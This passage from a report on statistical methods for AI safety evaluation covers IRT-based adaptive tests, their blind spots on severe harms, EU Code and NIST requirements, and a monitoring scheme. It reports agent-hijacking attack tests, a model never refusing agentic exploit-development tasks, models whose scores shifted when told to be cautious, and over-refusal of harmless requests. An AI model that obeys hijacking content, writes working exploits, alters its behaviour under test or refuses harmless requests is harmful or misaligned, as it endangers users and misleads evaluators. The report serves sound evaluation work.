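A bound from random prompts also has limits. *New Report*, from NIST (the US standards agency that houses CAISI), introduces statistical guidance published in February 2026. The guidance distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider population of similar questions. A safety claim is nearly always about that wider population, so it needs the margin of error for generalized accuracy, which is larger.

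People who want a harmful answer also choose their prompts rather than drawing them at random. A record of zero failures under one method of choosing prompts is weak evidence of how a model will do under another. In CAISI's tests, none of the public attacks hijacked an agent running GLM-5.2, even though CAISI picked the best of 31 attacks for each model and task. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 held out against these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models.

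Collecting one answer per prompt can also miss rare failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time will pass a single trial 99% of the time. Repeated trials help, but running 40 prompts ten times each doesn't replace running 400 different prompts, because a model's answers to the same prompt tend to agree.

### Severe harms that the test skips

The selection rule picks items only by their information, which does not depend on severity. A request for a nerve agent and a request for an insult provide the same information if they have the same discrimination and difficulty.

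The most severe requests may well be among the least informative, since developers train models hardest to refuse them, and most models do. For a model of ability 1, an item with a = 1 and a difficulty of −4 gives 0.0066 of information, about 1/38 of what an item matched to the model's ability gives, so a 40-item adaptive test drawn from a large bank will not select it.

Rivera and colleagues left 188 of their 5,255 items out of the bank, either because the items had no valid answers or because every model's answer got the same mark. This is sensible for comparing the models in the cohort. But a request that every current model refuses is a good test of a future model whose fine-tuning has damaged its safeguards.

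Scoring can also discard severity. AIR-Bench grades how serious each violation is, but Spagliardi and colleagues reduced the grades to safe or unsafe to fit the 2PL. A slightly careless answer and a complete set of instructions then count the same. They list this as a limitation and suggest IRT models for graded answers.

An adaptive test can also miss whole categories of risk. The 38-item adaptive test ranked models well on AIR-Bench, but it left at least 276 of the 314 risk categories untested. A model that had become dangerous in one of those categories would probably have kept the same score.

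No selection rule can make up for harms that are missing from the bank. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Benchmarks that test whether a model refuses single requests provide some evidence about weapons and cyber offence, but very little about loss of control or manipulation. Even within cyber offence, results depend on the test format. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 plainly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits as an agent.

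The best remedy is a fixed block of severe prompts that every model receives in full. The publisher should keep this block out of the ability score and report every failure instead of an average. If a model fails none of 300 prompts drawn at random from a well-defined population, the result gives an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate for that population.

### What official guidance asks for

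A developer that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. Its evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for all three, from evaluation design to documentation. The table compares an adaptive score with these requirements and other official requests.

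| Request | How an adaptive score does |
|---|---|
| Reproducible results (European Commission) | Well, if the publisher keeps the full audit record |
| External validity (European Commission) | No better than the benchmark behind the bank |
| Elicitation that matches what misusers could achieve (European Commission) | Possible, but the calibration may no longer hold |
| Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour (European Commission) | Not at all |
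| A disclosed statistical model and its assumptions (NIST) | Well, and the publisher needs these anyway |
| Worst-case statistics where the aim is to assess risk (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Badly, because an ability summarises typical behaviour |

External validity is the hardest of these. Rivera and colleagues warn against basing consequential safety claims on their factors, or on any benchmark score, without evidence that these measures agree with others and predict the behaviour in question. They think safety evaluators have barely begun to collect such evidence. Their short tests show that fewer items can reproduce a benchmark's scores, but not whether those scores predict safety in use.

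One provision of the Code may tempt developers to rely on short tests, because it exempts them from independent external evaluation of a given risk if their model counts as "similarly safe" to an earlier, accepted model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks that measure both general and risk-specific capabilities.

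A short adaptive test is too imprecise for this purpose. If each score has a standard error of 0.3, the upper bound on how much more capable the new model is would typically be 0.70, even if the two models were identical. Lowering that bound to 0.2 would require each model to answer about 540 well-matched items with a = 1, or 135 with a = 2. Even then, identical models would meet the standard only half the time.

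CAISI already uses IRT in official evaluations, though not for adaptive testing. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) fitted an IRT model with equal discriminations to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek's model scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 ± 28. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap implies that GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

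CAISI also used IRT to estimate one of DeepSeek's benchmark scores, 32% on a set of cyber challenges, from a subset of the questions, and marked the score as imputed. The GLM-5.2 report repeats the score without a standard error, though it gives one for the scores around it. Readers need a standard error more for an imputed score than for an observed one.

The GLM-5.2 report used separate IRT fits for overall and cyber capability, but gave results for safeguards and resistance to hijacking as plain rates. This division is sensible because IRT is useful for comparing capabilities across many tasks, while a claim about harmful behaviour is easier to check from the failures themselves.

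Official guidance has not settled how far evaluators may cut costs. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which invited comments on a draft NIST guide, says such evaluations can't meet every objective but can be useful when time, expertise or resources are short. The International Network considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of evaluations are good practice. It recommends automated evaluations mainly as a baseline or screening tool, alongside periodic human review.

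### Monitoring that triggers a full test

A short test fits the Code best as a screening tool. Besides the full assessment, the Code calls for "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a date, an amount of training compute or a change in user access. These evaluations need not meet the full assessment's standards for validity and elicitation, and their results can lead to a deeper assessment.

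The claim at this stage is only that the model has changed, which is the easiest of the four claims to support. If the item bank stays the same and the model's ability barely changes, many calibration errors affect both scores equally and cancel out. Testing three abilities every week with 25 items each also takes only 3,900 answers a year, fewer than answering all 5,067 of Rivera and colleagues' items once.

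The publisher should choose the alarm threshold with false alarms in mind. Suppose each short test has a standard error of 0.3 and the publisher compares its score with a precise baseline from a full test. At the usual 5% level, 156 tests a year would produce about eight false alarms. Requiring a shift of 0.9, or three standard errors, would reduce this to about one every two years.

A shift of 1.69, the median when Rivera and colleagues told models to be cautious on every question, would set off that alarm more than 99% of the time. A shift of 0.3, typical when the instruction applied only to one harm category or trigger phrase, would set it off about 2% of the time. Averaging nine weekly tests with different items would raise that rate to about 50%. Alarms should respond to both increases and decreases, since a higher refusal score can mean that the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

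Researchers disagree about whether the short test should be adaptive. Rivera and colleagues recommend both fixed and adaptive short tests for frequent checks, while Spagliardi and colleagues consider fixed subsets better suited to continuous evaluation. The choice probably depends on how much the model's ability changes. During training, ability can change a lot, and an adaptive test adjusts to it. A deployed model's ability should stay nearly constant, so an adaptive test would keep choosing from the same part of the question bank. A fixed set matched to that ability level would be about as precise and would show which answers had changed.

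A monitoring scheme could work as follows.

1. Run the full fixed evaluation before release, including the severe prompts, and store every answer as the baseline.
2. Run the short test every week and after any change to the weights, system prompt, safeguards or serving software. Add a random sample of severe prompts each time.
3. After an alarm, repeat the short test with new items. If the shift is still there, or if the model fails a severe prompt that it passed before, run the full evaluation again.
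4. Have people search for new attacks during the full evaluation, since neither the short test nor the fixed questions will find them.
5. Repeat the full evaluation on a schedule even if there has been no alarm, because a dangerous change in a single category may never move the short test's score.
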